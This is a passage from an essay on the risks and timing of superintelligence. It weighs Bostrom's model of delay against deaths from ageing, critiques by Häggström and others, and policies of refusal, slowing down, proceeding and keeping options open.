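Bostrom's 2013 paper also recommended a rule of thumb, to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome and not worry much about how good it is. The reasoning behind such a rule is simple:

1. Nobody can undo extinction, but survivors may be able to improve a disappointing future.
2. Survivors will know more than people do now, and may have far better advisers.
3. People should therefore concentrate on survival now and leave the other questions until later.

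Nielsen's argument is a problem for the last step, since survival may never be settled. Fast change is also a problem for the first step. Vinge imagined two states racing to build military superintelligence, each convinced that whoever got there first would win for good. They spy on each other with ever better tools, and the race speeds up until both take enormous risks in its last hours. He thought this might end in extinction. But if one side won, it would have settled who rules the world before anyone had debated what to do with it. If lock-in can happen that early, it may be too late for the survivors to make that choice.

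Forethought concedes that much of the work could wait, because more capable machines will be able to help with it later and early efforts may turn out to be irrelevant. For these reasons it would often cut its estimate of the work's value sharply, but it says that even a 90% cut can leave the work well worth doing, since some opportunities close early. A reply on Forethought's newsletter calls the argument for postponing "generally overstated".

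Both sides seem right about different questions. Nobody has to decide now how a million-year-old person should avoid boredom, or whether bliss at sunrise is better than a game with real stakes. People can try such things and stop, at least until they change so much that they no longer want to stop. It is riskier to postpone questions about who controls the first superintelligent machines, whether anyone may own conscious programs, and who may claim the stars, because the answers create powerful owners with the means and motive to prevent anyone from reconsidering those answers.

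This means that two very different kinds of danger can arise in a good future, and only one resembles catastrophe in being hard to undo:

| | Catastrophic failure | Personal losses, such as boredom or lost purpose | Large moral mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Estimates for this century run from about 1% to near certainty | Likely for some people, though most adapt to losing paid work | MacAskill expects them, but they are less likely if many kinds of future come close to the best |
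| Severity | Could kill everyone and prevent all later lives | From passing grief to the loss of most of what made someone who they were | From slight waste to cruelty on an enormous scale |
| Visibility | Usually obvious, though perhaps too late | The people affected notice, unless they edit the feeling away | Perhaps nobody notices |
| Reversibility | None after extinction | Good at first, but poor after centuries of gradual change | Good until somebody gains lasting control |

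Ordinary incentives do more to prevent harms that are easy to see. Nielsen points out that airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fifty-fold in fifty years, because a crash is immediate and obvious, and the company suffers for it. Markets do much worse when harm is slow or falls on outsiders, as with asbestos and air pollution. A civilisation that mistreated contented digital minds would have no comparable event to investigate. The dangers of success may therefore deserve more deliberate attention than their severity alone would suggest, at least where they are also hard to reverse.

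### The cost of waiting

Any delay in developing superintelligence would harm people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the toll at 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

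His simplest model covers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligent medicine could permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means whenever *x* is below about 97%.

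As Bostrom has told his critics, this doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable, because the model leaves out nearly everything except average length of life. The 97% figure also depends on how much a very long life is worth to the person who begins it. If only the first 150 years count as hers, as they might on David Lewis's view, the break-even risk falls to roughly 73%. If medicine added just 20 healthy years, it would be 33%.

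Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of delay reduces the risk from AI, but some people die who would otherwise have lived to benefit. Starting from a 50% risk of catastrophe, his formula gives these results:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
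| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delays are justified when safety work moves at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting gains too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, it is soon finished. Bostrom also expects research to go fastest once people have the finished system to study, so a pause just before release would achieve more than the same pause earlier. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in many of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

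The formula probably makes short delays look too harmful. It spreads 40 years of remaining life evenly, so that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die every year. Bostrom himself puts the actual figure at about 62 million, or 0.75%, because most people alive today are far from old age. With the lower rate, the delay of 9.4 years becomes about 20. Twenty years is somewhat too high, since these people's death rate will rise as they age, but the advice to hurry still depends partly on a simplification.

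It depends much more on leaving out everyone who isn't yet alive. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that if future people count equally, cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He explains in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned to cover this perspective too, but put it off to keep the paper short and might never get to it. In the discussion of the paper, he replied that he wouldn't defend concern for existing people alone as the correct view, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible one.

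In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still worries that policymakers will take Bostrom's conclusion and forget the qualifications. He objects that Bostrom ignores what existing people want, which often includes a future for later generations. He thinks most people would find it outlandish to be asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

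The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A heart patient risks his own life and can refuse the operation. If superintelligence went wrong, it would also kill healthy children and people who had voted against it. Those who die of old age during a delay haven't agreed to wait either, and Bostrom is right that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from haste. But most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to find a cure in time. On that view, we can't simply subtract one set of deaths from the other.

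### Refuse, slow down, proceed or keep options open

In *Enough* (2003), the environmental writer Bill McKibben argues that people in rich countries already have what they need for a good life and should turn down technologies that would remake human beings, especially the genetic design of children. He argues that a runner whose parents had chosen her genes for endurance couldn't be sure that finishing a marathon was her own achievement. If everyone refused such technologies, they would avoid most of the dangers of a plastic utopia and many of the new threats to survival. But people would still suffer from cancer and old age, and the old would find it harder than the middle-aged to accept that they already have enough.

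Vinge thought refusal wouldn't work, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets it first. The historical record is mixed. The Soviet Union supports his view, since it signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme to make them. But scientists have been able to clone mammals since 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. Refusal has lasted better where there was little to gain from the technology, and superintelligence would offer more than any technology before it.

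Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he wrote in his 1998 replies would be "ever so much safer". In 1993 he had compared the start of the singularity to an avalanche that a small push can set off, and thought people might at least choose the way it started. Slowing down is the only one of these policies that clearly helps with both kinds of danger, provided that engineers use the extra time to test machines and everyone else uses it to argue about what the machines are for.

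A badly run pause could also make matters worse. Bostrom warns that if it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed one. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. A worldwide ban might become permanent, and the authority that enforced it might become a tyranny. He is more comfortable with a leading developer using its head start to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. However, he notes that leads in AI are now a matter of months.

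Bostrom's advice for people now alive is roughly to proceed and adapt, which suits problems that people can notice and correct. Someone who loses her sense of purpose can look for another, and a society that dislikes its artificial nannies can go back to human ones. The approach is a poor fit for extinction, which no one could correct afterward, and hardly better for dividing up galaxies, which may also be hard to undo.

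Keeping options open is meant to address those cases and is compatible with the other policies. MacAskill's proposals include preventing dictatorship after the arrival of advanced AI, making some commitments explicitly temporary, and slowing the growth of machine intelligence. For example, a rule that no claim to another star system lasts longer than fifty years would let explorers set out without permanently deciding who owns the system. People alive today would give up almost nothing under such a rule, unlike under a long pause, but someone would have to enforce it against settlers light years away.

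Bostrom says waiting would be much less deadly if medicine could soon cut the death rate from ageing by 90% without superintelligence. Most people alive today could then expect to live through a fifty-year delay, which by his estimate would carry no more risk of death than a wait of under ten years does now. That would give people decades to make AI safer and to argue about everything else. But they would have to start living much longer, the wish that troubled Vinge most, before they had worked out what very long lives would do to them.
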